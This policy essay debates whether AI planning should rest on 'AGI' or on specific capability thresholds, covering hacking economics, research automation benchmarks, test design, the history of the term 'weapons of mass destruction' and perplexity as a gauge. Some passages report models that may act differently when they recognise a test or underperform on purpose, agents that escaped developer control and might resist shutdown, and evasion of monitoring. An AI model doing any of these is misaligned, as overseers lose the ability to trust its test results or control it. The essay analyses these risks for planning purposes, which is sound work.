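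If each attempt to shut down a hospital has about an 8% chance of success, a criminal who has to pay a team of experts every time might give up. But if an attempt costs a few hundred dollars, the criminal can attack a hundred hospitals and expect to shut down about eight. The danger comes from combining moderate skills and repeating the attack cheaply, so no test of a single skill or a single attempt would reveal it.

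The HAWK attack shows how much can come from combining ordinary parts. It used well-known tools but applied them much more thoroughly than anyone had before, according to a cryptographer's blog post, *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026). Two agents, both copies of the model, investigated the central idea. The first rejected it too early, but the second found a way to make it work, and they exchanged messages until they agreed, so a test with a single agent might have recorded a failure.

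The cost of using many copies can also fall quickly. OpenAI's earlier mathematical results used swarms of 10,000 agents. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that by October each result cost between $100 and $1,000. A planner who dismissed the earlier results because few people could afford a swarm would have had little time to reconsider.

However, small improvements in the number or quality of defenses can compensate for very large increases in the number of attackers, according to *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026). The paper studies thousands of attacking programs that can each try something different. These are more dangerous than copies of an ordinary computer worm, which all use the same trick and so usually all succeed or all fail against any one target. When attackers are independent, a million unlikely attempts may include one that works.

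Suppose a network has six defenses and each stops 90 percent of the attempts that reach it. One attempt in a million gets through all six, so a million independent attempts have about a 63 percent chance of at least one success. Each added defense of the same quality offsets a tenfold increase in attempts, so three more would cut that chance to about 0.1 percent.

That works only if the defenses fail independently and the attackers don't learn from each other. One flaw in software that runs all nine defenses would defeat them all at once. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did communicate, and hundreds joined in. Planners therefore need tests with many agents that can share what they find.

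Planners can also write better thresholds. The health ministry could ask how many hospitals a gang with $20,000 could shut down in a month. That question accounts for every step of an attack, its cost and the number of attempts. Mitre's question about a million expert programmers has the same advantage.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Automated AI research could bring forward the dates of every other capability on the list. Suppose planners expect AI to reach a hacking threshold in four years and a biological one in six. After a year, AI takes over enough research to double the pace of progress. The hacking threshold is then one and a half years away instead of three, and the biological one is two and a half years away instead of five. If the health ministry needs four years to build new laboratories, they won't be ready in time, even though the planners made no mistake about biology.

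AI research requires writing code and running experiments, but also deciding which experiments are worth running and what the results mean. Researchers call that judgment "taste". *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on part of this process. It measures taste in designing and interpreting experiments, but not in choosing which problems to study.

The eight new research tasks cover work such as selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts. In each task, the model being tested describes an experiment, and a separate AI model writes the code and reports the results. The tested model then designs the next experiment. The separate model is the same in every run, which keeps a tested model from scoring well just because it writes good code. The tested model may use up to 40 hours of computing time on a single chip, within a total of 120 hours.

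The comparison group was 24 people with recent experience at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. At least two attempted each task, with the same coding assistant and limits but no AI help with their decisions. Each model was scored against the best human attempt on the task. If that expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model got a multiplier of two.

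Of the 20 models tested, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3. That is like taking about 17 hours to reach a result that took the best expert 40 hours. The estimate is rough because there were only eight tasks, and its 95 percent confidence interval is 1.15 to 4.37. The average run cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for a human expert.

Since December 2025 the multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before. At the new rate it grows about sixteenfold in a year, while at the old rate it would not quite double. A planner who had projected the old rate forward in late 2025 would have been wrong within months.

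Other results in the paper are less dramatic. The quality of the models' final results, regardless of computing time, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. Models are getting much faster at matching experts, but their lead over experts isn't growing as quickly. Fable 5.1 also rarely repeated an experiment to check whether the result was luck, while the strongest human researchers took care to do so.

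Real research is also usually messier than these tasks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop. Choosing which project to pursue is also hard to grade. Anthropic built a test from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and estimates that human researchers agree with the test's preferred answers only 77 percent of the time.

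Jaffe and Sherburn also searched 540 of the models' final submissions for a component that didn't exist in earlier research and found none. The human experts' submissions contained none either, which weakens this result as evidence against automated research. Much progress in AI may come from combining known methods well.

They put their trend into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, and the median date for superintelligence moved forward by about 19 months. They call this a naive extrapolation rather than a forecast, and it assumes that progress on small tasks on one chip reflects progress in a large laboratory. The exercise is useful even to a planner who believes neither date, because it shows that changing one estimate about AI research moved the arrival of every ability that superintelligence would include in the model.

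Capability-specific planning usually starts with a particular harm and derives a test from it. AI R&D automation doesn't fit this approach, even though AI companies already set thresholds for it, because it has no particular victim and no single ministry is responsible for it. A useful response would be to bring forward the deadlines in every other plan as soon as research speeds up.

### Tests that miss the ability

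A plan can list the right danger and still rely on a bad measurement of it. When Anthropic first asked Claude to improve the attacks on AES, Claude barely tried because it considered the task impossible. A tester who stopped there would have recorded that Claude couldn't do it. A researcher then told Claude that it needed more encouragement, and Claude rewrote its own instructions to look for new ideas. After a few more short prompts and about a billion tokens (fragments of text) of output, it found an improved attack.

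Weak elicitation of this kind makes a failed test hard to interpret. Few testers can spend $100,000 on one item, while a hostile government could easily spend more. Refusals also make results hard to interpret. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of TasteVal's eight tasks, and Jaffe and Sherburn treated those runs as missing. Scoring them as zero would have made both models look less able than they were.

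Testers also run out of difficult questions. Once a model solves Zero Energy on all 12 attempts, a stronger one can't score higher, and the test is saturated. Speed and cost can still distinguish models on a saturated test, as they did for the two Astra models after both had solved the task in every completed run. Most of TasteVal's tasks can measure models well beyond expert level, because the best possible score is far above what the experts achieved.

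Once models are capable enough, the speed at which people can check their answers may limit testing. Claude took about a week to find its AES attack, and two Anthropic researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. The HAWK attack was much easier to check because they could run it and see whether it recovered a key. A plan that relies on fast warnings should, where it can, use tests with answers that can be checked by running them.

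A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. The newer Claude models that behaved better in AISI's replay of its July incident may have done so partly because they noticed the test. A model could also hide an ability by doing badly on purpose. Unless a model cheats, its success at a task such as breaking a cipher is therefore better evidence about its abilities than a failure, which could be deliberate.

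The models that planners most need to examine may be out of their reach. Anthropic's November attack on encryption came from unreleased models. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) complains that the US government wouldn't say which encryption the companies' private discoveries affected, which left the public and most security experts to work from "breadcrumbs". On December 6 OpenAI and Anthropic said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*). They may well be right, but outsiders couldn't check. There is a good reason for the secrecy, since publishing an attack would help criminals use it, but it means that a public list based on released models can be months behind.

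Foreign models are even harder to test. A British tester can download an open-weight Chinese model, but can't run one that a Chinese company keeps private. If the company reports that model's scores in coding and mathematics, analysts could use the general factor to estimate its hacking ability from the pattern in other models, as in the invented table. The estimate would have a wide margin of error and would fail if the company had trained the model specifically for hacking, but it would be better than assuming the model can't hack because no one has tested it.

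These problems weaken the claim that specific capabilities are easy to measure, but they are not reasons to prefer AGI as an anchor. A score for AGI would suffer from the same weak elicitation, saturated tests and hidden models, and it would need far more tests. Planners should leave a margin below each threshold and, when the stakes are high, treat a model's failure on a test as a reason for more testing.

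### Is a longer list a general concept under another name?

Defenders of capability-specific planning can answer much of this criticism by adding AI R&D automation and autonomous operation to the list. Tracking R&D automation gives planners warning that other thresholds may come sooner, and tracking autonomy shows how much work one person could hand to many copies of a model. Neither addition would have led anyone to test codebreaking, so planners would still need to search regularly for dangers missing from the list.

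With these additions, though, the list no longer covers only specific harms. A threshold for hacking hospitals concerns one harm, while automated research and autonomy matter because they make many harms more likely. They also require many skills. An automated researcher has to write code, do mathematics, plan weeks of work and interpret surprising results. Anthropic's threshold is AI that could replace all of its researchers at competitive cost, which resembles some definitions of AGI but covers only one profession.

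These broad items bring back some of the difficulties of defining AGI. Jaffe and Sherburn had to choose the tasks, the people for comparison and what counted as matching them, and people who define AGI disagree about the same choices. The multiplier would have been higher if Jaffe and Sherburn had compared models with the average expert instead of the best attempt, and it might have changed again if they had also tested the choice of research topics. Google's threshold of having "substantially accelerated" AI progress also leaves plenty of room for argument.

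The difficulties are smaller, however, because the subject is narrower than AGI. An inspector at an AI company could find out how many experiments people still design and whether progress has sped up since last year. The answer wouldn't depend on whether the model could count coffee mugs or follow the plot of a film. A system could pass a threshold for automated research without meeting most definitions of AGI, and planners would still have good reason to act.

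The longer list therefore brings back a general concept, distinct from AGI, of how fast AI is improving overall and how many separate dangers that improvement affects. Planners can make a rough estimate of that pace and update it every few months without deciding whether AGI has arrived. Critics who accept this can still reject AGI as a trigger, but they can't also claim that tracking a set of unrelated capabilities is enough.

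## Does planning still need a general concept of advanced AI?

A planner could stop using AGI as a trigger and still want a general concept of AI more capable than today's. Some people who urge governments to prepare for AGI don't claim to know where it begins. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, the paper behind Mitre's Senate testimony, Mitre and Joel Predd call the threshold "unknown, potentially unknowable". They argue that governments have to prepare anyway, because increasingly advanced AI will keep changing economies and armed forces whether companies cross the threshold "today or tomorrow".

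The Dispatch's *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a commentary that the Center for a New American Security also posted, goes further, conceding that nobody knows how to define AGI, whether it is possible, or whether people could control it. It still urges policymakers to take precautions against the worst outcomes.

These are good replies to anyone who thinks a vague term excuses doing nothing, but they don't establish which precautions to take. To say which, the commentary has to describe the danger of a system that changes its own design, improves before people realize what is happening, and escapes control. An official can act on that description. Without using the word AGI, testers can already measure how well AI does parts of AI research and whether agents go beyond their assignments.

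The better argument for a general concept is that it prompts officials to look for dangers missing from the list. In 2025 an official responsible for AI and hacking had little reason to ask whether a model could find a flaw in the mathematics of a cipher, but one responsible for whatever much more capable AI might do would have had a reason. The second official's job is to ask what else could go wrong, which doesn't require a threshold for AGI. Congress gave the Pentagon's new committee part of this job by telling it to write a policy for systems more advanced than any existing ones.

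A general label also helps people rehearse. In RAND's series of "Day After AGI" exercises, participants play senior members of the National Security Council and recommend a response to a crisis. The name is enough to bring the right people together, but the exercise's writers must then supply the facts, such as which company has built what and who else knows, because "AGI has arrived", like "war has broken out", is too vague to respond to.

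*AI National Security Scenarios*, which reports on a workshop held by the Canadian think tank CIGI, concludes that governments must prepare for a full range of futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. The extreme case is useful even if unlikely, because it makes planners consider many AI abilities arriving at once. They might not do that if each office rehearsed only its own emergency.

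### The precedent of "weapons of mass destruction"

Security policy has often relied on loose terms. Mitre used "weapon of mass destruction" in his testimony without defining it, and most senators would have understood him. Governments have acted on that phrase for decades, so perhaps they can act on "AGI" too.

The phrase guided action before anyone defined it. In January 1946 the UN General Assembly's first resolution set up a commission on atomic energy, whose tasks included proposing how to eliminate atomic weapons and all other major weapons "adaptable to mass destruction". The resolution didn't list the other weapons, but it was clear enough to give the commission a goal and start negotiations.

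A definition of weapons of mass destruction followed in August 1948, when a separate UN commission on conventional arms needed to know which weapons were outside its remit. The definition covered atomic explosives, radioactive materials, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon with comparable destructive effects.

Later agreements needed more or less precision depending on what officials had to do under them. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans putting nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction into orbit but doesn't define "weapons of mass destruction". This has caused little trouble, mainly because nobody is known to have put a borderline weapon in orbit. Inspectors need much more detail. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists specific chemicals and sets the quantities above which governments must declare a factory. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats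 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a partial exception. It bans biological agents of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, rather than listing specific germs. That wording covers organisms nobody had engineered in 1972. But the convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons program for years after signing it. A list of germs wouldn't have solved that enforcement problem by itself.

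A definition can also be precise but useless for planning. American criminal law counts ordinary bombs and grenades as weapons of mass destruction. A jury therefore convicted one of the Boston Marathon bombers of using such weapons, for homemade pressure-cooker bombs that killed three people. The definition is clear enough for prosecutors to apply, but a general who used it to plan for mass destruction would prepare for the wrong thing.

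Loose use of the phrase also caused problems. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American officials often spoke of Iraq's "weapons of mass destruction" as one threat. Someone who heard evidence of chemical shells could end up fearing a nuclear bomb, which is far more destructive. The intelligence was also wrong, so better vocabulary might not have prevented the war. Still, separate claims about each type of weapon would have been easier to check.

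This history supports using a loose term to start work on a subject and assign people to it. But once officials had to inspect a factory or punish someone, they needed a more precise rule, and they usually wrote it for one kind of weapon.

The term "AGI" is also less clear than "weapons of mass destruction" was in 1946. The older phrase had unclear limits, but everyone agreed that it covered the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. The disagreement over Astra showed that there is no agreed example of AGI.

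AI planners could copy the structure of the 1948 definition, which combined a list with an open clause covering anything comparable to the listed items. An AI version could list serious attacks on critical networks, help with biological weapons, and escape from human control, then add any other ability that could do comparable harm. Codebreaking would fall under the open clause. Someone would still have to decide what counts as comparable, but that is easier than deciding whether a machine is generally intelligent.

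### RAND's five problems without the word AGI

Mitre told the Senate that AGI presents "five hard national security problems". Rewriting each problem without the term can show what the term contributes.

| Mitre's problem | The problem without "AGI" |
|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | A rival suddenly gets AI that can disable a country's cyber forces before they can strike back |
| Systemic shifts | Armed forces that adopt AI widely get much better at some part of war, such as finding hidden missiles, and the balance of power changes |
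| Empowered nonexperts | AI gives people without special training enough help to make a dangerous weapon |
| Artificial entities | An AI system acts outside its developers' control and resists attempts to shut it down |
| Instability | A government builds up its arms or attacks because it thinks a rival is about to gain a decisive lead through AI |

The new wording of the nonexpert problem loses nothing and makes the problem easier to study, because it describes uplift. Mitre pointed out that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is different from building one. The organizers of the laboratory trial with novices tested much the same gap without having to decide whether the models were AGI.

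Planners can also address systemic shifts without a general concept of advanced AI. Mitre cited a 2010 book by Horowitz, who later became a leading critic of planning around AGI, to support the claim that adopting a technology can matter more than inventing it. The two men largely agree on this problem. One of Mitre's examples is the contest between forces that hide and forces that search. Planners could measure AI's effect on that contest in exercises by counting how many hidden missile launchers the searching side finds with and without AI. Software that only analyzes satellite pictures could change the result.

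Replacing the general concept with specific capabilities loses a little more for wonder weapons, because the cyber strike in the table is only Mitre's example of a larger category, which includes any weapon that appears suddenly and decides a conflict. Planners can't list weapons that nobody has thought of, but they can watch for AI that does weapons research much faster than people do. That ability is fairly general, but it is still narrower than matching people at most cognitive tasks.

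For artificial entities, the new wording is better in one way. OpenAI's agents went outside their developer's control in July 2026, even though experts didn't agree that AGI existed. Anyone who thought loss of control would only be a problem after AGI would have expected it too late. However, Mitre also imagined an AI system that becomes "an independent actor on the global stage". Officials might have to treat it somewhat like a hostile state or a terrorist group. Such a system would need to obtain money and computers, influence people, and adjust its plans when opponents responded. Planners can describe that combination without the word AGI, but testing each skill separately could miss it.

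Instability is the one problem planners can't analyze without the term "AGI," because it depends on what people believe. Mitre said that perceptions of AGI's feasibility could become "as critical as the technology itself." Suppose a Chinese leader thinks an American company is six months from AGI and that China will then be helpless. The leader could order an attack even if that belief was wrong and the leader's idea of AGI was unclear. An American analyst who avoided the word could not report what the leader feared. Central bankers similarly have to track rumors that a sound bank is failing, because the rumors can cause a run on it.

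This requires the analyst to find out what the leader means by AGI and what the leader would take as proof that it had arrived. The analyst can do that without deciding what AGI really is.

Splitting the subject into five problems can also hide how they affect one another. In a talk in June 2025, Mitre stressed that progress on one could make another worse. For example, a government might rush its own research to keep a rival from getting a wonder weapon first, which could frighten the rival and leave less time to check whether new models stay under control. Or it might encourage companies to publish model weights so that allies can adopt AI quickly, which would also help criminals. Five offices could each reduce their own risk and still increase the total. Someone therefore has to look at all five problems together, and "advanced AI" is a good name for what that job covers.

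The practical steps that Mitre recommended don't depend on the term "AGI" either. They are that government should understand the current technology, give military users enough computing power to experiment with it, and prepare for contingencies such as loss of control or a surprise Chinese lead.

### Signposts and "no-regrets" actions

Some planners want to combine a general concern about advanced AI with specific tests. About 80 people from government, industry, universities and nonprofits discussed how to do this at a roundtable in the US Capitol on September 18, 2025. The Federation of American Scientists organized it with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu took part.

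Panelists in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) broadly agreed that confusion over the meaning of AGI makes it harder for policymakers to assess risks. They wanted definitions based on what systems can do, and thought existing benchmarks were a poor guide to strategic danger. But their own suggestions differed widely. One described AGI as the equivalent of millions of programmers limited only by computing power. Another spoke of "deception machines" that leave governments in a permanent fog of war. A third meant a system that can "automate the process of automation" by speeding up AI research.

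These are three different systems. A system could flood a country with convincing lies and still be mediocre at programming. Defining AGI by capabilities therefore didn't settle what AGI is, but it did identify three separate dangers that someone could test for.

The federation's proposals are more useful when they drop AGI and set thresholds for "advanced AI". The federation suggests three thresholds: automating a substantial part of research and development, working alone over long periods, and contributing meaningfully to military or strategic decisions. Automated research is also one of Toner's milestones, and METR's time horizon gives a rough measure of a model's ability to complete long tasks. The threshold for military decisions needs the most work. A model that writes a helpful summary for a general arguably already contributes to a decision, while a model that chooses targets contributes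 far more. An agency would have to specify which decisions count and how much people still check the model's output.

The federation would pair these thresholds with signposts, observable events that indicate an assumption is failing or a new phase has begun. For example, participants wanted governments to watch for increased activity around biological weapons as AI improves, since that could be an early sign that AI is making such weapons easier to develop. This monitoring would complement tests of models by tracking what people do with them.

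Participants also distinguished escalation over AI from escalation through AI. In the first case, a state might sabotage a rival's laboratory to stop the rival from getting ahead. In the second, an AI system that advises commanders might mistake an exercise for an attack. The two need different signposts, since a planner would look for the first in intelligence about a rival's intentions and for the second in tests of military software.

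The roundtable's other main idea was to take "no-regrets" actions, which are worth taking across a wide range of futures. The federation's options include government testing of advanced models, war games, secure channels for companies to report incidents, and an office modeled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center to combine information from different agencies. That office could identify the conflicts between Mitre's five problems.

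"No regrets" is a slight overstatement, since a specialist who tests models for the government can't repair a hospital's network at the same time. A stricter test is whether a purchase would still be worthwhile if AI stopped improving tomorrow. A testing laboratory would be, because existing models already need testing. A Manhattan Project for AGI probably would not be. Panelists were also skeptical of that idea because AI research is largely open, global and private.

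Some preparations would be valuable only if AI improved very quickly, and wasteful or harmful otherwise. For example, a government might want to take the most important hospital computers off the internet in that situation, but not under normal conditions. No-regrets planning can't justify such a step in advance, so planners need a way to decide when the situation has changed enough to warrant it.

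### Assumption-based planning

Signposts come from assumption-based planning, a method that James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed for the US Army and published in 1993. Planners start with an existing plan and ask what could make it fail. The method has five steps:

1. List the assumptions in the plan.
2. Find the ones that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. An assumption is load-bearing if the plan would have to change without it, and vulnerable if some plausible event could make it fail during the life of the plan.
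3. Choose signposts that would show an assumption becoming more likely to fail.
4. Choose shaping actions, which try to keep the assumption true.
5. Choose hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

Suppose a health ministry wants to protect hospitals from criminals who use AI. When a company gives network defenders access to a powerful new hacking model, hospitals will have three months to find and fix their weaknesses. The ministry assumes criminals will need at least four months to get an equally good free model, which leaves one month to spare. (These figures are illustrative.)

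The plan also assumes that hospitals will have electricity. This assumption is load-bearing but not very vulnerable, because hospitals have generators. The plan may also assume that gangs will keep demanding payment in cryptocurrency. That could easily change, but the plan would work just as well if gangs wanted cash. The assumption of a four-month gap is both load-bearing and vulnerable, so the ministry concentrates on it.

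The signpost has to appear before the plan fails. The ministry therefore decides to act if any free model matches the hacking score that the best restricted model reached only three and a half months earlier. Hospitals would then still have two weeks to spare. The theft of a restricted model's weights would be another, much more urgent signpost.

As a shaping action, the government helps AI companies protect their model weights from theft. As a hedge, the ministry hires a repair company that can fix the most important systems in six weeks, and hospitals practice working on paper. If the signpost appears, the ministry calls in the repair company and shortens the deadline for everyone else.

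This kind of planning handles uncertainty about AI quite well. The ministry can't know when the gap will close, but it knows what a smaller gap would mean for hospitals. "AGI will not arrive before 2035" would be a poor planning assumption, because people could disagree about whether it had already proved false.

A general idea of advanced AI is still useful in the first step, because planners often overlook assumptions they have never had to question. Asking what a far more capable system would change can expose them. Planners may assume, for example, that people will choose the experiments at AI companies, or that thousands of AI agents won't work together without permission. In most plans, they also assume that AI will keep improving at roughly its recent pace. That assumption deserves its own signpost, because if it fails, many dates in many plans will be wrong at once.

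### Can one number measure overall progress?

OpenAI has proposed perplexity as a general gauge. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI companies should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, endorsed the measure on November 30, 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

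Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. Suppose a model predicts the next three words of a passage one at a time and gives the correct words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Multiplying these gives 1/64, and the cube root of 1/64 is 1/4, which is the model's typical probability per word. Perplexity is 1 divided by that number, so it is 4. This means the model's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice among four equally likely words.

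A better model might give each correct word a probability of 1/2. Its perplexity would be 2. A model that was certain of every word and always right would score 1. For a passage of *n* words, the formula is

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

where each *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. In practice models predict tokens rather than whole words. Researchers usually plot the logarithm of perplexity, also called pretraining loss. In the example it falls from 1.39 for the first model to 0.69 for the better one.

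Better prediction can require real ability. For example, working out what a computer program is supposed to do helps in predicting its next line. Pachocki regards the many techniques for building AI products as mostly ways of using the intelligence that comes from learning to predict. If he is right, perplexity tracks a common cause of many separate abilities, and planners worried about those abilities rising together would want to measure that cause.

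The first published figures come from *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which analyzed OpenAI's scores for 13 models on unseen material from the company's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times faster. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity itself went from falling about 2 percent a year to about 14 percent.

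This would be a good signpost for a planner who had assumed a steady pace. But OpenAI published the scores only in November, nine months after the apparent change. A government that wants to use this gauge needs regular access to the scores. It should also treat the exact rate cautiously. OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of unseen text (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

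The bigger weakness is that perplexity covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a December 4 reply by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, makes this point. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results, to teach it to solve science problems, write code and behave as an assistant. Pretraining loss doesn't depend on that second stage.

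Loss does not reliably track capability across OpenAI's models. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's reply. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

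A planner who watched only perplexity would have wrongly concluded that AI progress almost stopped after GPT-4. Mowshowitz finds little difference between the perplexity scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Yet the AGI score devised by Hendrycks and colleagues more than doubled between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

### A gauge is easier to use than a limit

Altman and Brockman propose that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and a company could pass each threshold only by showing that it had adequate safeguards. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that perplexity is their "closest approximation of model IQ".

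Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if one didn't. Downes (2026), in a short commentary that shares their essay's title, *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, because Altman and Brockman do say the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But a planner can't use that condition as a trigger until someone puts a number on it and names who will judge whether it has been met.

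A limit also gives companies a reason to manipulate the number. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example, in which a developer trains a very capable model never to use the letter Z. The model would give zero probability to any word containing a Z, and a single zero makes the whole product in the formula zero. Its perplexity on ordinary text would then be infinite, so it would appear very weak and pass under any limit. Inspectors would notice that trick, but they might miss subtler ones. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan also thinks companies could make their loss look worse at almost no cost without weakening their models.

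Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of AI acting against human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in some of its training tasks contributed to recent incidents. Lower perplexity could then indicate less danger in one respect and more in another.

Companies could also keep inventing better training methods while the limit stopped them from using these on larger or stronger models. If the limit later ended, or a thief sold the methods to a company that ignored the limit, capabilities could jump. Larsen and colleagues point out that nearly every proposal for slowing AI has this problem. They still favor a limit if a reasonable third party judges compliance, because it would gain time and companies could improve the standard later. They would prefer a limit that also restricted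 the buildup of unused methods.

Even an accurate perplexity score doesn't show which dangerous capabilities a model has. A health ministry told that log-perplexity has fallen by 0.1 still doesn't know whether a gang can use AI to hack a hospital. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, observed that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of perplexity. Pachocki also acknowledged that the measure is detached from tests that people can act on.

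Computing power, the other common general measure, has a similar gap. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. A warning system set at 10²⁶ operations would have missed them because developers had learned to train more capable models with less computing power.

Kaplan would keep pretraining loss and add three measures: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. This is a sensible mixture. Measuring overall capability would have caught the gains in o3 that perplexity missed. No average score would reveal the specific danger of a model evading monitoring, and faster AI research would be a sign that planners' other dates might be too late.

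These measures would be most useful to planners if a sudden change led to more testing rather than automatically triggering an emergency. When perplexity began falling seven times faster, for instance, a government with access to the scores could have rerun its cyber and biology tests and checked the deadlines that depended on them, without having to say whether the new model was AGI. Companies would have less reason to manipulate a number that only led to more testing, and a false alarm would take up some testers' time.
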